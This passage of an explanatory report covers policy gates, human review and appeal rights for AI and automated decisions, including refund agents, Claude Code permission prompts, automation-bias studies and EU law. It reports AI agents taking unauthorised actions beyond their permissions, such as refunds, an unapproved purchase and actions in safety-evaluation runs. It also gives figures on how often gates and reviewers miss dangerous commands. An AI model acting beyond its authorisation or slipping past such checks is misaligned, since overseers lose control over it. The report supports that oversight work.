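The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The gate missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Those attempts were a different kind of misbehaviour, but the contrast is a reason to ask a vendor whether its test cases were real.

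In a larger test in August 2026, the gate blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), according to the software company Hyrax. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the gate caught more than manual review did. The March test used different cases, so the August result does not show that the gate had improved.

### What those rates would mean for refunds

Suppose a gate with the March error rates checked the refund agent's 6,000 daily refunds. Coding and refunds are different tasks, so this is only an illustration. The result depends heavily on how many refunds are unauthorised:

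| | 60 unauthorised | 6 unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds caught | 50 | 5 |
| Unauthorised refunds missed | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate refunds blocked | 24 | 24 |
| Share of blocks that are false alarms | 32% | 83% |

The gate is equally accurate in both columns, wrongly blocking about 24 legitimate refunds (0.4% of nearly 6,000). When there are fewer unauthorised refunds to catch, those 24 make up most of the blocks. A company that improves its agent can therefore expect a larger share of the gate's blocks to be wrong.

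The gate can still be useful, because a supervisor could review all 29 blocks in the second column in about an hour, at two minutes each. If there were 60 unauthorised refunds and the gate used only the first stage, it would miss only about four but would block about 505 legitimate refunds. Reviewing every block would then take nearly 19 hours a day instead of two and a half. Whether catching six more unauthorised refunds justifies the extra 16 hours depends on the size of the refunds, and at an average of $40 it doesn't.

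False alarms also do more harm here than in coding. A coding agent can usually find another way to do a task after a wrongful block, but a customer whose refund is blocked may go without the money. The company should therefore send blocked refunds to a supervisor instead of closing the request.

To use this calculation, a company needs its own rate of unauthorised actions, which it can estimate by reviewing a random sample of refunds, including ones that the gate allowed. Published counts are a poor substitute. SC Media reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs, but the institute was testing how agents behave under stress, and one run can contain many actions.

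Clearer policies can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a range of models as gates and compared policies that only defined each rule with policies that used examples. With definitions only, OpenAI's model caught 87.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of acceptable actions. With examples, it caught 98.1% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. At those false-alarm rates, the gate would block about 180 of the company's legitimate refunds a day with definitions only, and about 67 with examples. Writing good examples may therefore help more than switching models.

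Exact rules and a model-based gate also work well together. The $100 limit applies even when the model misjudges a request, so ten bad refunds it missed could cost at most $1,000. The model can catch a suspicious $60 refund that the limit would allow.

### Rules that resist exact wording

Koch lists both proportionality and fairness as things that software can't safely reduce to an exact rule. Fairness is difficult partly because it often involves a comparison. Even if a single refusal is wrong, it doesn't show whether the office refuses one group more often than another with similar claims.

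Mavračić is more optimistic, suggesting that a policy card could include fairness thresholds, which software would monitor like any other limit. Suppose the threshold is reached at the office's 50th refusal of a disabled claimant. Blocking that refusal does nothing for the previous 49 people, and the 50th may not be entitled to the benefit. The threshold is useful for prompting someone to investigate all 50 refusals, but reaching it is not a good reason to block one of them.

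*Governance-as-Code* replaces vague standards with measurable substitutes and records the choice. To look for bias in the advice chatbot, it used 500 questions that varied only in what they implied about the customer, and compared eight features of the answers, such as how strongly they recommended something. Three of the eight differed significantly between groups. A check like this can keep a biased system from going into use. According to the paper, however, the check will miss any bias that the eight features don't capture, and passing the checks could create misplaced confidence.

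Proportionality raises a different problem. Whether an office should refuse a claim because one form arrived late depends on why it was late and how the refusal would affect the claimant. No list of acceptable excuses will be complete. But a gate can use an exact rule to detect when a late form is the only ground for refusal, and send every such case to a caseworker to decide whether refusal is proportionate.

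### Rules that go out of date

The purchasing agent that ordered from an unapproved company relied on an old supplier record, and a check against the same record would have let the order through. A check can also become outdated when the AI system changes. The advice chatbot in *Governance-as-Code* drew its answers from a collection of documents that staff rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, its rate of false statements on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model had not changed.

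One remedy is to make changes trigger a new check. *Governance-as-Code* computes a digital fingerprint of the document collection and requires a fresh assessment when a change to the documents alters it. Expiry dates on policy cards also force someone to review the rules. Neither remedy detects when changes in the world have made a rule wrong. After a price rise, a $100 limit might hold twice as many ordinary refunds as before, and the company would notice only if it tracked how many refunds the gate holds and how often supervisors approve them.

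### When the gate itself fails

A gate can lose its connection to the order database or stop working altogether. The enforcement component then has to handle requests without a verdict. Engineers say that the gate fails closed if the component blocks these requests and fails open if it allows them.

Suppose the refund gate is down for two hours. Failing closed delays 1,200 refunds worth $48,000. Failing open pays them all on time, including about 12 unauthorised ones if the usual rate of 1% holds. At $40 each, those would cost the company $480, which may be acceptable to avoid delaying the other 1,188. However, the rate may be higher during an outage, because the same fault may have affected the agent or someone may have caused the outage to get payments through. As a compromise, the company could give the enforcement component a simple rule of its own for outages: pay refunds of up to $50,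 stop at $10,000 an hour and hold the rest.

For the benefits office, the better default depends on the action. If the software proposes to stop someone's existing benefit, failing closed keeps the payments going while staff repair the gate. If it proposes to award a new benefit, failing closed leaves an entitled person unpaid, so the office needs caseworkers who can check and release awards by hand.

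## Making human review able to change the outcome

A caseworker can correct a wrong refusal only if they notice the error. Suppose the benefits office reviews all 2,000 of its monthly refusals, including the 200 wrong ones. If the caseworkers notice 15% of the errors, they correct 30 refusals, and 170 people still go without money they are entitled to. If they notice 60%, they correct 120 and miss 80.

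A review that detects 15% of wrong refusals and one that detects 60% would each take 400 hours at 12 minutes a file, and cost $12,000 at $30 an hour. The cost per corrected refusal is $400 for the first and $100 for the second. Their paperwork would look the same, because in both a caseworker with power to award the benefit has opened every file and recorded a decision.

Counting overrides doesn't separate good review from bad, because reviewers also reverse refusals that were right. Suppose 200 of an office's 2,000 refusals are wrong. A team that catches 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 3% of the correct refusals makes 174 overrides (120 + 54). A team that catches 15% and wrongly reverses 8% also makes 174 (30 + 144). To tell the teams apart, the office has to know the right answer in some cases, for example by planting files with known errors.

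### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need five things before their work can change many outcomes, whether or not the claimant asked for the review.

| What the reviewer needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Information independent of the AI output | The reviewer sees the recommendation and its reasons, but can't open the underlying records or contact the claimant |
| Time | The average review is shorter than the time it takes to read the file |
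| Competence | Reviewers can't describe a kind of case that the software tends to get wrong |
| Authority | Changing a refusal takes a manager's permission, and managers rarely give it |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets count closed files, and staff have to justify overrides but not approvals |

A review can be worthless even when the reviewer has the power to change the decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme could also stop a debt notice in theory, but their targets rewarded the number of notices sent, and many processed them without a proper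 review.

A throughput target can penalise staff for disagreeing with AI decisions, even if the target doesn't refer to disagreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a decision should not harm anyone's career where managers measure staff on throughput. Suppose a caseworker has 150 hours a month to complete 750 files, or 12 minutes each. Spending an extra half hour on each of 40 doubtful files takes 20 hours, which leaves 100 files unfinished and makes the careful caseworker look like the slowest on the team.

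The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took even a little extra effort. An office that requires one click to confirm a refusal but a page of reasons to change it should therefore expect fewer corrections. It could instead require one sentence of reasons for either decision.

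### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People follow wrong advice (commission), or they miss a problem that the system did not flag (omission). Not every mistake made with a computer's help is automation bias, since the person might have made it anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a cleaner measure, which is the number of cases in which someone first judged correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the system's output.

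Wrong AI advice can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%. All the radiologists could see the images, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent these errors.

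People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both samples they rejected correct advice significantly more often.

The type of task may explain some of the difference. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the truth. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. If this pattern holds, over-reliance is the more likely problem at the benefits office, because a claimant's income and household are matters of fact. A lender predicting repayment might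 have more trouble with staff who ignore good advice.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

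The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how applicants would do. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

They then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked without AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. Those with the generic version were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

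Participants followed even the strongest recommendations about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), lenders with the generic version got back an average of 110 units for every 100 lent, but would have got 120 by following its recommendations.

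Although people rejected much of the advice, they did not correct for its discrimination. They departed from the recommendations partly to suit their own preferences, and 60% had said beforehand that they preferred German applicants. The generic version's preference for Germans pushed their choices further against Italians. The fair version did not remove the nationality bias either.

The results on gender are less clear. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The conference paper reports that the generic version turned this into discrimination against women, while the full report describes a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male participants.

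Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence that a review process is fair. The experiment is less informative about factual errors, because the professionals saw only the characteristics that the models could use and couldn't discover, for example, that an applicant's income was out of date. They were also deciding for a few euros, with no real job or loan at stake.

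The researchers then held interviews and group sessions with 13 of the participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when the guidelines conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but a benefits office could easily act on the complaints by writing down the grounds for changing a refusal and telling each caseworker the results of appeals against refusals they confirmed.

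### The study of 1,053 paid testers

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic looked at what happens when people have to approve one action after another. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

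Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the company's automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the gate's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of the testers' decline. However, people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may reflect a change in which testers were answering.

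Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study when it announced that the gate would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The setting was also artificial. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not protecting their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with the study. But most prompts are for safe commands, so most of those approvals are probably right.

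Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown for a whole task, compared with 3% of single prompts. This suggests that people exercise judgment when they have something substantial to judge, although 39% is not a detection rate, because a user may reject a safe plan that does the wrong job. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

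### Where reviewers do correct errors

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped much better with a faulty system. They decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect, and in August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault then fed the tool some wrong inputs, such as zeros for parts of a family's records, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

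De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when it called for an investigation and they needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. The power to override can therefore still be useful when overrides require approval.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) credits the workers' autonomy and their access to the correct information. They had the details of the call and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score that ignored the history looked odd. The evidence is limited because it comes from one county's records, not an experiment, and because the fault often changed the score only slightly.

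In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect and sometimes code that visibly failed a check. They readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran general checks that could not reveal the particular fault.

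People also appear to supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, according to company data in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Over the same period, the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically rises from about 20% to over 40%, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Experienced users may have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. But users may interrupt only to add a detail they forgot to mention, and the figures don't show how many harmful actions either group missed.

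| Setting | What could have revealed the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | The image | Accuracy fell sharply with wrong suggestions |
| Hiring and lending | No facts beyond those the AI used | Review did not prevent discrimination |
| Permission prompts | The text of the command | 13.6% caught, and fewer in long sessions |
| Code that failed a check | The failed check | Participants readily found the fault |
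| Child-welfare hotline | The call and the family's records | Workers followed wrong scores less often |

Reviewers did best where information from outside the output contradicted it. These settings differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause, and the permission prompts show that attention matters too, since reviewers could have read about the danger in them. But independent information is especially important at the benefits office, because a caseworker who reads only the claimant's file will also refuse the claim if the decisive fact is missing from it.

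Suppose this explains 100 of the 200 wrong refusals. Then even a caseworker who reads every file perfectly would catch at most half of the errors, so extra reading time could not bring detection to 60%. To do better, caseworkers would have to look at payroll records or telephone claimants. The software could help by comparing the income it used with the latest payroll record and marking any mismatch, which would let caseworkers see some of the errors they would otherwise miss.

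### Ways to catch more errors

People over-rely on AI less when they make their own judgment before seeing its recommendation, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. But if the review queue contains only refusals, caseworkers know what the software decided before they open a file. Mixing in 250 approvals would still leave 89% refusals, so caseworkers could safely guess that the software had refused. An even mix would take 2,000 approvals and at least double the 400 hours. The office could instead reserve this method for the most serious cases, such as claimants at risk of losing their homes, and send cases where the caseworker and software disagree to another caseworker.

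Showing the software's reasons is cheaper, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A reason such as "March payslip shows $2,140, limit is $2,000" gives a caseworker something to check, whereas "Low eligibility score" does not.

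A better interface may improve people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but there was no meaningful effect on accuracy. An office that tries a new interface should measure how many errors staff catch rather than rely on whether they like it.

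#### Fewer and larger review points

The contrast between plans and single prompts is the main evidence for asking people fewer, larger questions. Interviews are consistent with this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did part of their oversight before the agent acted, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky because tests can miss faults.

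If a late shipment entitles 300 customers to refunds, a supervisor could approve one plan listing the reason, amount and customers, instead of answering 300 prompts. A gate would then hold the agent to that plan. The supervisor may still overlook one wrong name among the 300, so this approach suits cases that share a single reason. The benefits office can't combine claimants like this, but it can replace separate approvals of income, household and residence with one decision on the whole claim.

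#### Workload caps and rotation

Asking for more reviews can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve reflexively, so the safest policy sends only some cases to people. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with this, although the study did not test a cap on requests.

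Suppose the office has 400 hours for review, and its caseworkers catch 15% of errors when they spend 12 minutes on each file. If they instead spent 24 minutes on each file in a random half of the refusals, they would catch more errors as long as their detection rate more than doubled. At a 60% detection rate, they would correct 60 refusals instead of 30. But the other 1,000 claimants, including about 100 wrongly refused, would get no review. The office can reduce this unfairness by choosing files that are more likely to contain errors, or avoid it by hiring more caseworkers.

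Picking the right cases also makes the work more bearable. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

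The choice of software also affects the workload, and a supplier's accuracy figure alone may not show by how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 claims a month, that gap would mean 960 extra reviews taking 192 hours, which is more than one caseworker's monthly hours.

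The case for rotating reviewers rests mostly on inference. If attention fades with repetition, moving caseworkers to other work after an hour or two should help. Rotation could also preserve skill if that work includes deciding some claims without the software. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills rusty. A caseworker who only confirms refusals could similarly lose the ability to recognise a bad one. An office that introduces rotation should compare detection rates before and after to check whether it works.

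#### Second reviewers

Adding a second reviewer doubles the hours, and it catches more additional errors when the reviewers are good than when they are poor. If two caseworkers each catch 15% of errors independently, together they catch about 28%, or 55 of the 200. If each catches 60%, together they catch 84%, or 168.

In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the errors one reviewer misses tend to be hard for the other to catch too. In Anthropic's figures, for example, the automated gate missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053. The second caseworker should at least not see the first one's decision, and would add more by checking a different source, such as payroll records.

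#### Training

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. This gives them practice in spotting errors, which a slide about bias does not. General awareness exercises have some support. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment on hiring with AI, in which bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. But that was a laboratory result about social prejudice, so it is weak evidence of whether a caseworker would notice a wrong income figure.

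### Can the law require awareness of automation bias?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but not to reduce the bias itself. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether anyone could enforce this requirement.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a provider that puts a warning in the manual but never checks whether it works has not met this duty. They reject the defence that nobody can observe what a caseworker is thinking, because courts already decide questions about inner states, such as whether a defendant acted with intent.

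Proving a breach would still be difficult. A caseworker who confirms one wrong refusal may have deferred to the software or misread the file. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and recreating a particular review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

It also requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold set by the tool's provider. A reviewer who still judges the selection fair may be deferring to the tool or may have good reasons, and EU discrimination law does not treat the provider's ratio as decisive. The right decision is often easier to identify in benefit claims, because the rules usually determine who is entitled.

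The duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the benefits office sets the workload, training and targets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a matching duty, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. This is a sensible reading, but the article doesn't mention automation bias.

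Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers could comply by encouraging reviewers to distrust the software and reject too many of its outputs. The Joint Research Centre experiment shows that people can reject good advice without becoming any fairer. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". If the final version requires providers to measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, authorities will have a more concrete requirement to enforce than awareness of the bias.

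For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect proof to come mainly from experts who examine the conditions of review, using records such as the time stamps on decisions. Some cases would need little psychological evidence. If the log shows that one caseworker confirmed 500 refusals in five hours, an average of 36 seconds each, an authority can find that the office allowed too little time without establishing what the caseworker was aware of.

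## Giving affected people a way to contest a decision

If caseworkers catch 15% of the benefits software's 200 wrong refusals each month, the other 170 go out, and it is up to the recipients to object. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the office corrects about 14 refusals (170 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 13.6) and about 156 stand.

The share of people who appeal matters more here than the quality of the hearing. If the office decided every appeal perfectly, it would correct 17 refusals instead of 14. If three times as many people appealed and the success rate stayed at 80%, the office would correct 41.

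### From notice to remedy

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. The EDPS warns that individuals may not know that an automated system has made a decision about them. Claimants who receive a refusal letter at least know they have lost something, but a job applicant whom software ranks 300th may hear nothing. A line in a privacy policy that the applicant accepted months earlier is poor notice. Notice should arrive with the decision and explain the software's part in it and how to object.

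The reasons have to be specific enough for the person to find a mistake. "You do not meet the income condition" does not help a claimant whose employer reported a one-off bonus as regular pay. The letter has to give the income figure, its source and the limit. Reasons can also be specific but false, for example if a language model writes a plausible explanation afterwards without access to what the eligibility software did.

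The claimant also needs somewhere to send the challenge and enough time to prepare it. An online form that accepts only preset grounds shuts out anyone whose problem isn't on the list. A 30-day limit that runs from the date on the letter leaves little time if the letter takes a week to arrive and the employer takes three weeks to send a payslip. The office also needs a deadline for replying. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, an organisation normally has a month to tell people what it has done about a request, and can extend this by two months. At the benefits office, the first missed payment comes 14 days after the refusal, so an answer within the legal limit could still arrive after the rent is due.

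Suspending a decision during the appeal protects people who already receive a benefit, because the office keeps paying them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could end someone's welfare payments. A new applicant has no payments to continue. The office could make provisional ones, but it would then have to recover money from people who lose their appeals, and the prospect of a debt may put off the poorest claimants.

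The reviewer must be able to decide the claim afresh, with any new evidence. A reviewer who checks only whether the first decision followed the rules will uphold a refusal that applied them correctly to an incomplete file. Even a reviewer who can decide afresh may defer to the software, as caseworkers do before a refusal goes out. One safeguard is a second, independent review that nobody has to request. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public health insurance programme, an insurer that upholds its own denial on appeal must forward the case to an outside reviewer.

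When a claimant wins, the office should pay the award and the arrears, and it must correct the record that caused the refusal. Otherwise the software may read the same wrong income figure next month and refuse the claim again. The procedure should then cover other people with the same problem. Appeal systems easily leave this out, because the claimant who has just won has no reason to ask for it and the others don't know they can.

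### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

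A benefits office would normally rely on a law that authorises automated decisions, and that law must contain its own safeguards. The EU Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, that these safeguards must include the same three rights.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, after a negative report from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions, but the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. On SCHUFA's view, it would have owed OQ no explanation, and the lender generally couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

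A bank employee's signature on each refusal therefore does not take the score outside Article 22. But the ruling depends on how closely lenders follow the score, which is a question of fact (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a lender often departs from the score for good reasons, the score may not count as a decision.

The ruling's implications are less clear for an office that runs its own software and employs its own caseworkers, because the Court was concerned about a gap between separate organisations. A claimant could still argue that caseworkers who change 30 of 2,000 refusals confirm 98.5% of them, which sounds like "almost all cases". That figure isn't conclusive, because careful caseworkers would confirm 100% of refusals if the software never made a mistake. Evidence that 200 of the refusals were wrong and the caseworkers let 170 of those through would be stronger. If caseworkers judge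 each claim for themselves, Article 22 does not apply, and the claimant has to rely on the ordinary appeal rights in benefits law.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. A data protection authority can therefore act against an unlawful system before anyone complains.

### What an explanation has to contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her an adequate explanation. The company supplied nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the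 ruling, decided that it had done enough. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in the Austrian court.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision system worked and why it produced its result, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check her own. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation.

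It suggested that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough for them to contest it. This would help a claimant whose income the office had recorded wrongly. If the letter says that $150 less in March would have led to an award, she knows which figure to check. The letter would help less if the software had counted a disability payment that the regulations exempt, because it could be accurate without mentioning the payment. She should therefore ask for a copy of her data, which the GDPR gives her a separate right to obtain.

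A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access in such cases.

This right to an explanation is certain only for decisions that Article 22 covers. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader, because it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, whether or not a human took part. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, except for critical infrastructure. People who consider that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

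Article 86's start date is in some doubt. The article is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026, the Act's original date. A deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. Until a court settles the point, building an appeal on Article 86 alone would be unwise.

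| Rule | What the person can obtain | If a human is formally involved |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest, where automated decisions are allowed at all | Does not apply if the human really decides; may apply if a score in practice determines the result |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), the rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An explanation of the procedure and the result | Certain only where Article 22 applies |
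| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Still applies |
| UK *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Does not apply if the involvement is meaningful |

If a caseworker has properly considered a claimant's file, the claimant therefore gets an explanation under one of these four rules but has no right to contest the decision under any of them.

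### Proposed changes to the GDPR, and the UK's reform

Article 22 is still in force unchanged, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it. The proposal was part of a wider package on data rules, separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. It kept the three exceptions but turned them into conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made the same objection.

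According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member state governments' first compromise text dropped the weakening of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later version expressly restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. The summary of that position in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to automated decisions.

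Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report in June that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Parliament must adopt its position before negotiations can start, and it had not done so by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

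Changes to access requests could matter more to people who want to contest a decision, because they use these requests to obtain their data and an explanation. The Commission wanted organisations to be able to refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. This might have let a lender refuse a request from a rejected borrower gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, would allow refusal on this ground only where the organisation can show that the person had an abusive intention, for example because they offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit.

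The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. Until February 2026, its law contained the same prohibition as Article 22, and an organisation needed one of three specific justifications to automate a significant decision. The 2025 Act now allows such decisions on most legal grounds if the organisation provides the safeguards, though it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The main protection is now a procedure that the affected person has to start, and at the invented benefits office only one person in ten would do so.

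### What appeal statistics show

Medicare Advantage insurers often require patients to get approval, known as prior authorisation, before a treatment. KFF, a US health policy organisation, counted nearly 53 million such requests in 2024. Insurers denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 81% of those in full or in part.

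These figures do not show whether AI made or recommended the denials. Some insurers use predictive software in their reviews, but federal rules require a doctor or another qualified professional to review a denial made on medical grounds. Humans therefore made those decisions, at least formally.

Content moderation involves many more decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and larger platforms must let users complain free of charge. According to European Commission figures from early 2026, users challenged about 165 million decisions this way over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found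 against the platform in 52% of the cases they closed.

Platforms automate much of their moderation, and they must tell users whether they used automation in a particular decision. But the Commission's totals combine automated and human decisions, so readers cannot tell from them which kind users get overturned more often. The Act also requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise how complaints are handled, and not to handle them with software alone.

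#### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

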